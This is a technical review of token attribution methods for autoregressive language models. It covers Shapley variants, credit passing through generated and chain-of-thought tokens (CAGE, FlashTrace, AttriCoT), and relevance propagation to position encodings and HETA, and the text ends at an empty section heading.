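Causal Shapley values are simple to interpret for text if we assume that each token depends only on those before it. The formula then fills each gap by sampling a word that fits the text before the gap, ignoring the text after it. The resulting inputs would often be ungrammatical. For "The film was ___ good", it could pick "directed", which Shilpika and colleagues' method would avoid because it uses the text on both sides of the gap. This problem disappears if tokens are also revealed from left to right, because the known tokens then all come before the missing ones. Intervening on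 the known tokens then gives the same result as observing them.

### When the target is the cause

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, raise a different objection, about predicting a cause from its effects. In their example, a patient takes a diabetes test after breakfast. Blood glucose is 85, plus 0.4 times the carbohydrates eaten, plus 40 if the patient has diabetes, plus noise. A reading of 130 suggests diabetes if the patient ate 20 units of carbohydrate, since the expected reading is 93 without the disease and 133 with it. If the patient ate 100 units, the same reading is close to the 125 expected without diabetes. Eating more carbohydrates therefore lowers the predicted risk for a given reading, so ordinary Shapley values give a large breakfast a negative score, which a reader could mistake for evidence that big breakfasts protect against diabetes.

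Causal Shapley values make the same mistake here. Martin and Haufe's alternative observes the feature it is scoring but intervenes on all the others:

$$\phi^{cc}_j = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{j\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid x_j, do(S)] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(S)]\bigr),$$

where $Y$ is the real outcome, not the model's output. Breakfast now scores zero, but the scores no longer satisfy completeness. A modified version of asymmetric Shapley values also gives breakfast zero. However, it treats chains of causes inconsistently. If a feature affects the outcome only through a second feature, it gets credit, but if the outcome affects it only through a second feature, it gets none.

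Whether this criticism matters depends on what the scores are for. Suppose a prompt says that a patient's glucose was high but that she had just eaten, and the words "just eaten" make a language model less likely to suggest diabetes. A negative score for those words correctly describes the model, and is misleading only if someone takes it as a fact about diabetes. Martin and Haufe's method also needs a causal graph in which each variable has a fixed meaning, which they note is typically not true of images. Positions in a sentence don't have fixed meanings either, so the method has the same problem with them as PoSHAP.

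### Events, computation and reading

Three kinds of order could justify revealing earlier tokens first, and discussions of text as a "causal sequence" easily confuse them.

Frye and colleagues' distal version needs the order of causes and effects in the world the text describes, but text order often differs from it. "The picnic ended early because it rained" puts the effect first, while "It rained, so the picnic ended early" puts the cause first. Following the events would require someone to work out a reveal order for each sentence. Treating the writing of the text as the causal process doesn't solve the problem. People do choose each word partly because of the words before it, but a reviewer who writes "not good" probably disliked the film before writing "not". That dislike is then a common cause of both words, which is no reason to put either of them first.

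Another argument for crediting earlier tokens first is that the causal mask lets information flow only forward. In "not good", the representation of "good" can depend on "not", but the representation of "not" can't depend on "good". However, attribution scores divide credit among the input tokens, and changing the input "not" doesn't change the input "good". Dominik Janzing and colleagues distinguished a model's inputs from the features of the real world, and used this to argue that ordinary Shapley values are enough to explain what an algorithm does. Their argument applies to prompts because the user has fixed every token before the model starts. The mask does limit where the two words can combine, but their interaction needs both words, so its location doesn't determine how to divide the credit for it.

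The remaining reason to use text order is that it is the order of reading. This justifies left-to-right scores for the narrower purpose of measuring how the prediction changed as the text went on. For example, a safety researcher might want to know at which sentence of a long prompt a model became likely to give a harmful answer. Left-to-right scores show this directly if the same request follows every prefix, and the researcher doesn't need to make any claim about causes.

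The left-to-right score is hard to defend as a general measure of how much each token contributed. It evaluates each token without the tokens that follow, so an early token gets no credit for an effect that depends on a later one. In an example from Kelen and colleagues, two independent features play identical roles in the formula $(2X_1 + 2X_2)^2$, but the feature revealed second gets three times as much importance as the first. They conclude that asymmetric values are not always reliable for finding root causes, and recommend using them with additive models, where such interactions don't arise. Leemann and colleagues' result that transformers can't be additive suggests that this recommendation can't be followed for language models.

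One safeguard is to compute the scores in both directions, which takes only about 80 runs of the model for a 40-token prompt with masks. If a token doesn't interact with the others, its two scores are equal. In "not good", each word's scores differ by 3, which is the size of the interaction. The two mentions of "Tuesday" score 3 and 0 in one direction and 0 and 3 in the other, so the comparison also reveals a repetition that occlusion misses. However, a third mention between the other two would score 0 in both directions, so the comparison would miss it.

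### Few applications to language

No published work seems to apply asymmetric Shapley values to an autoregressive language model, and methods for other sequences mostly don't restrict the reveal order. The best known is TimeSHAP, which Bento, Saleiro and colleagues (2020) developed to explain how a recurrent network detects fraud in bank accounts. It replaces absent events with average ones and computes ordinary Shapley values, so a later event can enter before an earlier one. It uses the order of events only to save computation. Working back from the latest event, it looks for a point before which the events together have little importance, and treats those older events as one player. In the cases the network flagged as fraud, the latest event accounted for 41% of the score on average.

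*Explainable Artificial Intelligence Techniques for Irregular Temporal Classification of Multidrug Resistance Acquisition* (2024) extends TimeSHAP to models that make a prediction at every step, such as one for patients in intensive care. The extended method explains each prediction using only the steps up to that time. This resembles explaining each token of a reply separately, but it doesn't impose an order on the steps within each explanation.

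Tools for order-sensitive attribution already exist, so a lack of them doesn't explain the shortage of applications. *shapr* (2025), a package for R and Python, computes both asymmetric and causal Shapley values if the user supplies at least a partial causal order. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* combines strict rules about which features come first with adjustable weights, and varies the weights to show how much the scores depend on them. In *Beyond Shapley*, Companeetz, Cifuentes and Abriola (2026) prove that, for some simple models and distributions, exact asymmetric values can be computed in polynomial time even though exact ordinary values are intractable.

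One algorithm for tree-shaped causal graphs groups the orders in which features can be revealed, combining those that place the same features before the one being scored. It was tested on decision trees, and in a medical example it reduced 741 billion permitted orders to about 2,000 groups per feature. Such algorithms help little with text, because a strict left-to-right rule permits only one order. The harder problem for language is justifying that order. The justification is stronger for tokens the model generated, because changing an early one can change which tokens it generates next.

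## How should credit pass through tokens the model wrote itself?

Each token an autoregressive model writes is the output of one step and part of the input to every later step. Suppose a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". The word "noir" depends on both the prompt and "Le chien est", which the model has already written. An attribution method could credit the prompt or the earlier French words, or it could trace the credit for those words back to the prompt. The choice matters a great deal for long replies, because a reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer.

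### Naming the question

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for a generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things, which together form an Attribution Contract:

- the score, such as a logit or a log-probability
- what stays fixed
- the output to explain
- the generation process, such as writing from left to right
- the features that can receive credit

The translation allows at least three contracts. A local contract explains "noir" and lets both the prompt and "Le chien est" receive credit. Most of the credit goes to the French words, because they predict what comes next well. A prompt-conditioned contract also explains "noir" but keeps the generated prefix fixed, so the French words remain in the input but can't receive credit. Most of the credit then goes to "black". A span-level contract explains the whole of "Le chien est noir" and credits only the prompt.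 It should credit "dog" as well as "black", since "dog" accounts for "chien".

Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for treating a local explanation as an answer to a question about the prompt. For example, an engineer tracing a false statement in a summary might find that most of the credit went to the summary's own earlier words, and wrongly conclude that the source document played no part. The engineer should recompute the scores with those words fixed and only the document eligible for credit.

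Nguyen measured how much credit the generated prefix received by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B on 120 questions, with answers of up to 16 tokens. Under the local contract, the prefix received 29% of the total credit (ignoring signs), the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to chat-template tokens, much of it to the beginning-of-text token, which is an attention sink.

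Keeping the prefix fixed also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The two rankings had a rank correlation of 0.63 and shared only about half of their top five tokens. This happens because integrated gradients normally fades in the prompt and the prefix together, so they share the credit for their interactions. If the prefix is at full strength from the start, the prompt tokens get all of that credit, and those that interact most with the prefix gain the most. Some of the reordering may also come from numerical error, since integrated gradients is unreliable in this model when its router switches experts.

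The local contract for "noir" leaves credit on the French words, and the prompt-conditioned contract omits the prompt's influence on those words. A third approach is to pass credit back through the French words to the prompt.

### Adding up the paths

*Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* does this with a method called CAGE, short for Context Attribution via Graph Explanations:

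1. Apply an existing attribution method to each generated token, scoring all the text before it, including the model's own words.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their sum, so that the scores for each generated token add up to 1.
3. Treat the scores as links in a graph that point from earlier tokens to later ones.
4. For each path from a prompt token to the output, multiply the links along the path. The prompt token's score is the sum over all its paths.

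Suppose a prompt says that Tom has 3 apples, buys 2 more and eats 1, and the model replies, "After shopping he has 5, so he ends up with 4." Suppose also that masking a number lowers the log-probability of a later number by the following amounts, and that no other words matter.

| Number to explain | Masking "3" | Masking "2" | Masking "1" | Masking "5" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 2 | 0 | – |
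| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

After step 2, "5" has links of 0.5 from "3" and 0.5 from "2", and "4" has links of 0.3 from "1" and 0.7 from "5". The only path from "3" to "4" goes through "5", so "3" gets 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35. "2" also gets 0.35, and "1" gets 0.3. A method that used only the direct scores would give all of the prompt's credit for the answer to "1" and none to "3", the number of apples Tom started with.

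With $A$ for the matrix of links, CAGE computes all the paths at once:

$$Y = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = A(I - A)^{-1}.$$

The term $A^2$ contains the paths with two links, $A^3$ those with three, and so on. The sum is finite because every link points forward in the text. Each generated token passes on all the credit it receives, so the prompt tokens' scores for one output token add up to 1.

### How much the paths help

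The CAGE paper compared direct scores with path scores for five attribution methods, using Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It worked with whole sentences to save computation. It used two measures, RISE and MAS. RISE is the average probability of the original output as sentences are deleted from the prompt, so lower is better. MAS adds a penalty if the sizes of the scores don't match the drops in probability.

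CAGE did better in all 120 comparisons, by 11 to 16% on average, depending on the models and datasets. For occlusion with Qwen 3 8B, the RISE score improved from 0.305 to 0.230 on MoreHopQA, a set of multi-step questions. Some of the other improvements were negligible, such as one from 0.185 to 0.184.

A separate test used arithmetic problems padded with copies of "Unrelated sentence." A relevant sentence counted as covered if its share of the credit was between 0.5 and 1.5 times an equal share. CAGE covered more sentences in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average gain of 40%. However, this measure rewards evenness as well as accuracy. In one of the paper's examples, every second sentence of the prompt is padding, yet an explanation that credited every sentence equally would get a perfect score. Adding up paths tends to spread credit out, so part of the gain may not come from identifying the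 relevant sentences better.

### What clipping and multiplying leave out

Setting negative scores to zero makes a token that made a step less likely look the same as a token that had no effect. It also removes some support for the answer. If a prompt token makes a misleading step less likely, and that step makes the answer less likely, the token has helped the answer. The product of the two negative links would be positive, but CAGE sets both to zero. The paper accepts this loss because negative links can make scores flip sign from one step to the next and cancel out.

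An experiment with 100 MoreHopQA questions tested these choices on Qwen 3 8B. With occlusion, the direct scores had a RISE of 0.241 (lower is better) and CAGE had 0.186. Removing the division in step 2 raised CAGE's RISE to 0.212, and keeping the negative scores as well raised it to 0.214, so the division helped much more than the clipping. With a method that combines attention and integrated gradients, CAGE did slightly better without the division (0.346 against 0.351), although the paper says that relaxing either rule consistently made results worse. No version kept the negative scores and also rescaled them, so the experiment doesn't show how well a stable method with signed scores could perform.

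The division also hides how strong an influence was. If masking either "3" or "2" had lowered the log-probability of "5" by only 0.02, each would still have received 0.35. A model might produce a step mostly from what it learned in training, but CAGE would still distribute that step's full credit over the prompt. If no earlier token had a positive score, as can happen when a text states everything twice, the formula would divide by zero.

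Multiplying the links assumes that a step passes on its influences in the same proportions whatever comes next. Suppose a model writes "Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867", taking the city from one sentence of the prompt and the year from another. If the final answer uses only the year, sentence-level CAGE still credits the prompt sentence that named the city. Working with single tokens would help here, but a token's representation can also carry several pieces of information.

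Another way to include the reasoning is to explain the entire reply. *DeltaTrace* does this with the summed log-probability of the reply's tokens, so a prompt token gets credit at every point where it supported what the model wrote. In Tom's case, the drops in the table add up to 2 for "3" (36% of the total), 2 for "2" (36%) and 1.5 for "1" (27%). These shares are close to the CAGE scores. The approaches differ when the reply contains a digression. If the prompt mentioned Tom's blue hat and the reply repeated it, *DeltaTrace* would give the hat credit for that remark, while CAGE would give it none if the remark had no influence on the answer.

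DeltaTrace also keeps negative scores. It runs the model twice with the same reply, once on the real prompt and once with the words to be scored replaced by end-of-text tokens. It then works backwards through the network as ordinary backpropagation does, but instead of each operation's derivative it uses the actual change in output divided by the actual change in input. When both inputs to a product change, it splits their interaction equally between them. The scores add up to the measured change in the reply's log-probability and can be summed over names, sentences or passages.

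On Qwen3-8B, DeltaTrace had the best RISE of seven methods on 10 of 13 tasks, but the seven didn't include CAGE. The test rescored the whole reply, which is what DeltaTrace explains, so the results are weaker evidence of how well it explains the answer alone.

### Longer chains of reasoning

CAGE needs scores for every generated token or sentence, which is slow for long replies. Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, offer a faster method called FlashTrace. It uses the fact that attention adds up contributions. Source token $j$ contributes $\alpha_{ij} v_j$ to the token at position $i$, where $\alpha_{ij}$ is the attention weight and $v_j$ is a vector that depends only on the source. Its contribution to a whole span $S$ is therefore

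$$\sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij} v_j = v_j \sum_{i \in S} \alpha_{ij},$$

and the program has to process each vector only once. The score measures how much the span's combined representation would shrink without that contribution, with negative values again set to zero.

FlashTrace then works backwards in hops. The initial pass explains the answer. The scores that it gives to the reasoning tokens become weights, and the next pass explains the reasoning with those weights. If $w^{(k)}$ contains the prompt scores from hop $k$ and $\rho_k$ is the share of credit that went to the reasoning, the final scores are

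$$w^{(0)} + \rho_0 w^{(1)} + \rho_0 \rho_1 w^{(2)} + \dots$$

For Tom's apples, the first pass would give 0.3 to "1" and 0.7 to "5", and the next would split the 0.7 between "3" and "2", as in CAGE. By default, FlashTrace stops after one extra hop, and any credit still on the reasoning tokens is lost. For a target of 5,000 tokens, it took less than 20 seconds, while the fastest older method took over 38 minutes.

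Pan and colleagues motivate the method with an example from a single prompt. Reasoning tokens received about 80% of the credit, rising to over 90% as the reasoning got longer. The share of relevant prompt tokens ranked in the top 10% fell from 26% when the model answered directly to below 10% when it reasoned. It makes sense that long reasoning would receive more credit than Nguyen's 16-token answers, but one prompt isn't enough to estimate how much more is typical.

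Pan and colleagues' own results also cast doubt on the value of the hops. On MoreHopQA, RISE worsened slightly, from 0.127 with no extra hops to 0.128 with one and 0.133 with three, while MAS went from 0.209 to 0.205 and back to 0.209. They nevertheless describe the improvement from the extra hop as significant. Even without extra hops, FlashTrace had a better RISE than the best older method in their comparison, Information Flow Routes, which scored 0.146. Its advantage on this dataset seems to come from how it scores a span, not from tracing credit through the reasoning.

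Another of their tests used prompts that assign values to a chain of variables, with distracting text in between. In one version, FlashTrace ranked 70% of the relevant tokens in the top 10%, compared with 14% for Information Flow Routes. When *DeltaTrace* repeated the comparison on the same examples, FlashTrace scored 72%, Information Flow Routes 81%, and DeltaTrace's own method 94%. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the repeat ranked only the tokens in the body of the passage, while the original ranked the whole input. If so, the choice of eligible features, in Nguyen's sense, was enough to change which of the two earlier methods scored higher.

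Following only a few hops can still matter when evidence reaches the answer by many weak paths. In *Tracing the Evidence*, Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026) add up all the paths, as CAGE does, for models that reason about images. In one photograph, the relevant detail was an officer's cap, which ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct score, 51st by its strongest path and 2nd by all paths together. They chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how common such cases are. *Tokengeist* (2026) applies recursive tracing to conversations with several turns and can use either attention or ContextCite for each step.

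### Scores for the steps themselves

The steps of a chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before answering, are often of interest in themselves. In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) prevented all later tokens from attending to one sentence and measured how much the predictions for each later sentence changed. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) present AttriCoT, which instead deletes the step and recomputes the log-probability of every later step, leaving the rest of the text unchanged.

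A reply with 40 steps has 780 pairs of an earlier and a later step. AttriCoT covers them all with one run on the original reply and one for each deleted step, because a single run gives the probabilities of all the tokens after the deletion. It then fits a linear model in which each earlier step has a weight. If steps are deleted one at a time and the weights aren't penalized, the weights are occlusion scores. Deleting pairs of steps as well takes more compute and improved the results only slightly.

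Wei and colleagues tested AttriCoT on four reasoning models with 8 or 14 billion parameters. They deleted the top-ranked steps and measured the drop in the log-probability of a later step. This test favours AttriCoT, which computes its scores the same way. On grade-school maths problems, AttriCoT scored 231 for one Llama model, compared with 196 for the attention-blocking method from *Thought Anchors*. Wei and colleagues' own variant, which uses less compute and blocks attention in a single layer, scored 107. On logic puzzles, AttriCoT and the *Thought Anchors* method scored nearly the same.

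The scores also show that reliance on the question was high at the start of the reasoning, then fell, and generally rose again between 50% and 80% of the way through. Wei and colleagues think the models were checking a tentative answer against the question, but they haven't yet confirmed this.

Deleting one step at a time misses repeated information, which is common in chains of thought. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought*, an earlier study of arithmetic problems, used Shapley values for this reason. It replaced numbers in GPT-4's reasoning with underscores and computed the log-probability of the correct number in each slot.

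It also reused model runs. Explaining the last of ten numbers by the other nine takes 512 runs, one for each subset. Because of the causal mask, the same 512 runs also contain everything needed to explain the earlier numbers. Computing all the explanations separately would take 1,022 runs.

Like CAGE, the study set the occasional negative value to zero and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. In one example, credit was more spread out in more capable models, with an entropy of 0.80 for an early GPT-3 model, 0.97 for GPT-3.5 and 1.13 for GPT-4. One reader objected that Shapley values let a coalition form in any order, although order matters in language. But that is the order in which tokens are revealed to the model, not their order in the text.

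### Keeping the reply or writing a new one

Suppose someone changes the 3 in Tom's prompt to a 6. If the reply stays the same up to "After shopping he has 5, so he ends up with", the model will probably still continue with "4", because 5 minus 1 is 4. If the model writes a new reply, it will probably say 8 and then 7. With $x'$ for the altered prompt, $r$ for the original reasoning and $a$ for the answer, the two quantities are

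$$p(a \mid x', r) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sum_{r'} p(r' \mid x')\, p(a \mid x', r'),$$

where the sum runs over all the reasoning that the model might write.

Keeping the reply fixes its words but not the model's internal representations of them. The representation of "5" can still depend on the prompt, so some of the prompt's influence passes through the fixed text. Keeping the reply leaves out the prompt's influence on which words the model chose. Nguyen therefore treats rescoring the original reply and regenerating it as different contracts. Rescoring is appropriate for asking what supported this particular reply, and regenerating for asking what the model would have done otherwise.

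CAGE and FlashTrace are meant to include the influence on word choice without generating new text. But the tests of both methods rescored the original text, so they don't show whether a score of 0.35 for "3" is related to how often the answer would change in a new reply.

Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of regeneration directly. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten difficult maths problems, with one correct and one incorrect solution for each. For each sentence in a solution, they had the model write 100 new continuations from that point and compared the final answers with and without the sentence. The model often wrote an equivalent sentence again, so they counted only continuations in which the new sentence had a different meaning. The average solution had 144 sentences and would therefore need 14,400 continuations, while rescoring the fixed text would take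 about 144 runs.

They also tried interrupting the model after each sentence and making it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations mattered most, because they moved the model closest to an answer. With regeneration, sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about an earlier step mattered more. A calculation often follows from the plan, so the model will do it anyway if someone removes it.

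Bogdan and colleagues found an average rank correlation of 0.20 between the effects of blocking attention in the fixed text and the effects of regeneration on later sentences. The correlation rose to 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart, where there is less room for indirect effects. They consider this substantial because regeneration is noisy and the two methods measure partly different things. Even so, a correlation of 0.20 means that scores from a fixed text poorly predict which sentences would change a regenerated text.

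Regeneration can also mislead. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* changed a random number in GPT-4's reasoning by up to 3, discarded everything after it and let the model continue. Where the original answer was correct, GPT-4 still reached it 68% of the time. This could mean that the number had little influence, but one reader suggested that the model may have treated the change as a typo and continued as if the original number were still there. Bogdan and colleagues avoid this by letting the model write the replacement sentence itself. But if the model nearly always writes an equivalent sentence, few continuations are left to compare, even if the answer depends on that sentence.

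## Can position be traced through the model's internal computation?

Lu and Datta's method and OrdShap measure the effect of word order by moving words, which takes many runs of the model and feeds it a lot of gibberish. But most transformers also encode position inside the network, as an added vector or a rotation. A method that works backwards from the output could attribute part of that output to the position encoding without changing the text. Bakish and colleagues do this with layer-wise relevance propagation.

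### Dividing up the output, layer by layer

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) distributes the target score, called relevance, backward through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides each number's relevance among the numbers that produced it. The total stays the same at every layer, a property called conservation, so the inputs' scores add up to the target score. Completeness is a similar property, but under it the inputs' scores add up to the target score minus the score of a baseline.

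Sebastian Bach and colleagues devised LRP in 2015 to score the pixels of images. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (2019) adapted it to transformers to measure the importance of attention heads. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early transformer versions applied the special rules only inside the attention blocks and left out the blocks between them.

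Most of a network consists of weighted sums. If number $j$ is the sum of the contributions $x_i W_{ij}$, the usual rule gives input $i$ the relevance

$$\mathcal{R}_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, \mathcal{R}_j.$$

Programs add a tiny constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. If two inputs contribute 6 and 2 to an output of 8, their scores are 6 and 2. In a purely linear model, occlusion with zeros as the filler gives the same scores, as You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers*.

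Attention needs further rules because it multiplies numbers that all depend on the input. AttnLRP (Achtibat et al., 2024), which Bakish and colleagues build on, splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. It approximates the softmax linearly around the actual attention scores. *Transformer Is Inherently a Causal Learner* (2026) explains that the whole calculation can be written as the input times a modified gradient, so it needs only one backward pass.

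### The position vector's missing share

Suppose that, in a model like GPT-2, one coordinate of a token embedding is 3, the same coordinate of the position vector added to it is 1, and the rest of the network doubles their sum. The target score is then 8, and a relevance of 8 arrives at the sum. The rule gives 6 to the embedding and 2 to the position vector. If a program reports only the token's 6, the scores fall 2 short of the target score. Reporting the full 8 for the token would restore the total, but it would credit the token with the effect of its position.

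Bakish and colleagues prove that leaving out the position vectors breaks conservation in this way. In three sizes of DeiT, an image classifier, they found that this omission lost 17%, 22% and 9% of the relevance.

Their solution is to treat each input as a pair, consisting of a token embedding $E_i$ and its position. For added vectors, the position part gets

$$\mathcal{R}(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i}\, \mathcal{R}(z_i),$$

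coordinate by coordinate, where $z_i = P_i + E_i$ is the input to the first layer. The same rule covers the sine and cosine vectors of the original transformer, since they are also just added numbers. All the language models in the study belong to the LLaMA family, which uses rotary encoding, so the experiments didn't test this rule on text.

### Giving credit to a rotation

In models with rotary encoding, AttnLRP treats the rotation in each layer as a constant and passes all the relevance to the query and key, so the argument from conservation doesn't apply to these models.

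Bakish and colleagues argue instead from a constructed example, a tiny attention layer whose output depends only on the distance between two tokens. Standard LRP gives both tokens a relevance of zero, which they call unfaithful. However, replacing either token would not change the output, so zero is the right score for the words, but the explanation lacks a score for position.

Their rule for rotary encoding takes half the relevance of the rotated query $\tilde{Q}_i$ and half that of the rotated key $\tilde{K}_i$:

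$$\mathcal{R}(R_{i,k}) = \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{R}(\tilde{Q}_i) + \tfrac{1}{2}\mathcal{R}(\tilde{K}_i),$$

where $R_{i,k}$ is the rotation for token $i$ in layer $k$. The other half goes to the unrotated query and key, and from there back to the token and earlier layers. Each layer has its own sink, a place where position relevance collects and goes no further. Each token therefore has as many position scores as the model has layers.

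The weakness of this rule is that position's share doesn't depend on what the rotation does. Position gets half even at position 0, where the rotation leaves the query unchanged, and even for the slowest pairs of coordinates, which hardly turn over a short text. The rule would therefore assign relevance to position even in a model that ignored word order, where Lu and Datta's place scores would be zero. In effect, the rule measures how much relevance passes through a token's query and key, which reflects how much the direction of attention mattered, not how much position influenced that direction.

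The share also depends on how a programmer writes the formula. You and colleagues show this with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. If the program multiplies the first two numbers first, equal splitting gives them 6 each and the last number 12. If it multiplies the last two first, the scores are 12, 6 and 6. The same thing happens with the rotary attention score, which one can write in two ways:

$$(R_m q)^{\mathsf T}(R_n k) = q^{\mathsf T}(R_{n-m}\, k).$$

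Both sides give the same model output, but the two rotations on the left together get half of the relevance, while the single rotation on the right, for the offset between the tokens, gets a quarter.

A similar problem affects the rule for ALiBi, an encoding that adjusts each attention score in proportion to the distance between the tokens. Bakish and colleagues give each of the position numbers $i$ and $j$ a share of the relevance of their distance, $i - j$. (Their formula leaves out a minus sign, which is restored here.) If the distance has a relevance of 1, positions 2 and 1 get relevances of 2 and −1, but positions 102 and 101 get 102 and −101. The distance is 1 in both cases, so ALiBi treats both pairs identically.

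You et al. also question whether relevance should pass through the attention weights. They compared AttnLRP with an older variant, CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed and sends all relevance through the value vectors. In BERT classifiers of film reviews, CP-LRP agreed with occlusion better than AttnLRP did, and holding the weights fixed helped most in the middle and late layers. One suggested reason is that the softmax produces positive weights even when all attention scores are equal, and AttnLRP treats these default weights as evidence.

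Fixing the attention weights brings LRP closer to occlusion, but it also stops relevance from reaching the queries and keys, the only route by which rotary position could receive credit. The closer match doesn't show that position is unimportant, because occlusion with a filler tests the words and leaves their positions unchanged.

### How much position relevance adds

Bakish and colleagues compared AttnLRP, position relevance alone, and the sum of the two. Their generation test starts with an empty input and adds the most relevant tokens first. The area measure is higher if the model quickly returns to its original answer, and the error measure is lower if its output stays close to the original.

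| Model and task | Measure | AttnLRP | Position only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2 7B, film reviews | area | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 |
| | error | 7.629 | 6.792 | 6.521 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, film reviews | area | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 |
| | error | 8.065 | 3.918 | 4.915 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, multiple choice | area | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 |
| | error | 66.399 | 61.014 | 61.285 |
| LLaMA-3 8B, next token | area | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 |
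| | error | 41.704 | 40.538 | 40.474 |

For LLaMA-2 7B, the error fell by 14.5%. The models in the film-review tests had been fine-tuned as classifiers. On next-token prediction, the task closest to ordinary text generation, the area rose by only about 0.5% and the error fell by 3%. Bakish and colleagues suggest that the gain was small because the Wikipedia passages were long. They also report that position relevance alone reduced the error for Tiny-LLaMA by 51%, compared with 39% for the combined method.

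Position relevance alone came close to AttnLRP throughout and had a lower error in all four rows. The paper takes this as evidence that position carries much of the signal. But since position relevance is half of the relevance that reaches a token's query and key, it would rank tokens fairly well in any model that attends to the important words, even if their positions didn't matter.

Without the separate sinks, the area for LLaMA-2 7B dropped to 0.759, below AttnLRP's, and the error rose to 7.124. Bakish and colleagues attribute this to negative contributions in the final layers, which can cancel position relevance from elsewhere.

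### One number for word and place

The final map discards negative relevance and adds the rest together:

$$\text{score}_i = \sum_{d} \mathcal{R}(E_i)_d^{+} + \sum_{k}\sum_{d'} \mathcal{R}(P_{i,k})_{d'}^{+},$$

where $^+$ replaces negative values with zero. A reader of "not good" would see one number for "not" and couldn't tell whether the word or its place was responsible. The program does compute the two sums separately, so it could display them side by side, but the equal split would still make their ratio hard to interpret.

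Discarding negative values also breaks the conservation the rules were meant to ensure. If the position vector in the earlier example were −1 instead of +1, the target score would be 4, with 6 assigned to the embedding and −2 to the position vector. The map would drop the −2 and show a total of 6 instead of 4.

Tracing position in this way also requires a position encoding, which Kimi K3 doesn't have. In a model without one, relevance still passes through the layers that make word order matter, but the method ultimately assigns all of it to the tokens.

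Some methods split the computation without dividing up products. The talk abstract *Byung-Doh Oh on decomposing autoregressive LM hidden states*, from Ohio State University, describes how to write a model's final hidden state as a sum with one part per input token. The sum is exact if the activation function is piecewise linear. Leaving out a token's part shows how the next-word probabilities depend on that token, without running the model again. Oh found that the models relied mainly on words that often occur together, and less on grammatical links or expressions that refer to the same thing. The parts of this sum also belong to tokens, and none is set aside for position.

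### HETA: three signals in one score

*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, ICLR 2026) introduces a method designed specifically for autoregressive models. For a target token at position $T$, the method combines three quantities for each earlier token $i$.

The first is an estimate of how much information flows from the token to the target through the attention layers:

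$$M_i = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{l,h} \Phi^{(l,h)}(i \to T)\, \bigl\|V_i^{(l,h)} W_O^{(l,h)}\bigr\|_1.$$

The sum runs over layers $l$ and attention heads $h$. $\Phi$ multiplies attention weights along the paths from token $i$ to the target, the norm measures the size of the value vector that the token passes on, and $Z$ makes the scores add up to 1.

Next comes a measure of curvature from the Hessian $H$, the matrix of second derivatives of the target's log-probability with respect to the embeddings:

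$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \bigl\|\Pi_i H\, \Pi_i r_k\bigr\|_1.$$

Here $\Pi_i$ keeps only the coordinates of token $i$, and each $r_k$ is a random vector of +1s and −1s, which avoids having to compute the whole matrix. The last quantity is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the model's next-token probabilities $p$ and the probabilities $p^{(i)}$ after masking the token, $I_i = D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, p^{(i)})$. The final score is

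$$A_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

with $\beta$ and $\gamma$ both set to 0.5.

Pramanik and colleagues use second derivatives because a gradient can be zero where an input still matters. Their example is a function that stays at zero until $x_1 + x_2$ exceeds 2. Because the function is flat around the origin, both its gradient and its second derivatives are zero there.

Second derivatives are also supposed to capture interactions, which matter for word order. In the function used earlier for "not good", $-a + 2b - 3ab$, the interaction appears only in the mixed derivative with respect to both words, which is −3. The formula for $S_i$ uses only second derivatives within one token's coordinates, so it gives both words a curvature of zero. An appendix to the paper defines $S_i$ more broadly, using all the second derivatives that involve the token, and under that definition both words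 get 3. Whether HETA detects the interaction depends on which definition a program uses.

The masking term responds to order in the same way as occlusion. If the model can only continue the review favourably or unfavourably, masking "not" in "not good" gives a divergence of 1.52, and masking "good" gives 0.07. In "good not", masking "good" gives 0.46 and masking "not" gives 0.08. The scores change with word order, but the scores for a single text don't separate the effect of a word from the effect of its position. None of the three quantities can be negative, so the scores also can't show that a word lowered the target score.

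The paper describes $M_i$ as a causal gate because it is zero for any token with no path to the target. In an ordinary autoregressive model, though, every earlier token has a path to the target because softmax weights are always positive, so the gate weights earlier tokens without excluding any. It follows the causal mask but does not represent word order beyond what the attention weights already reflect.

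### What HETA's tests can support

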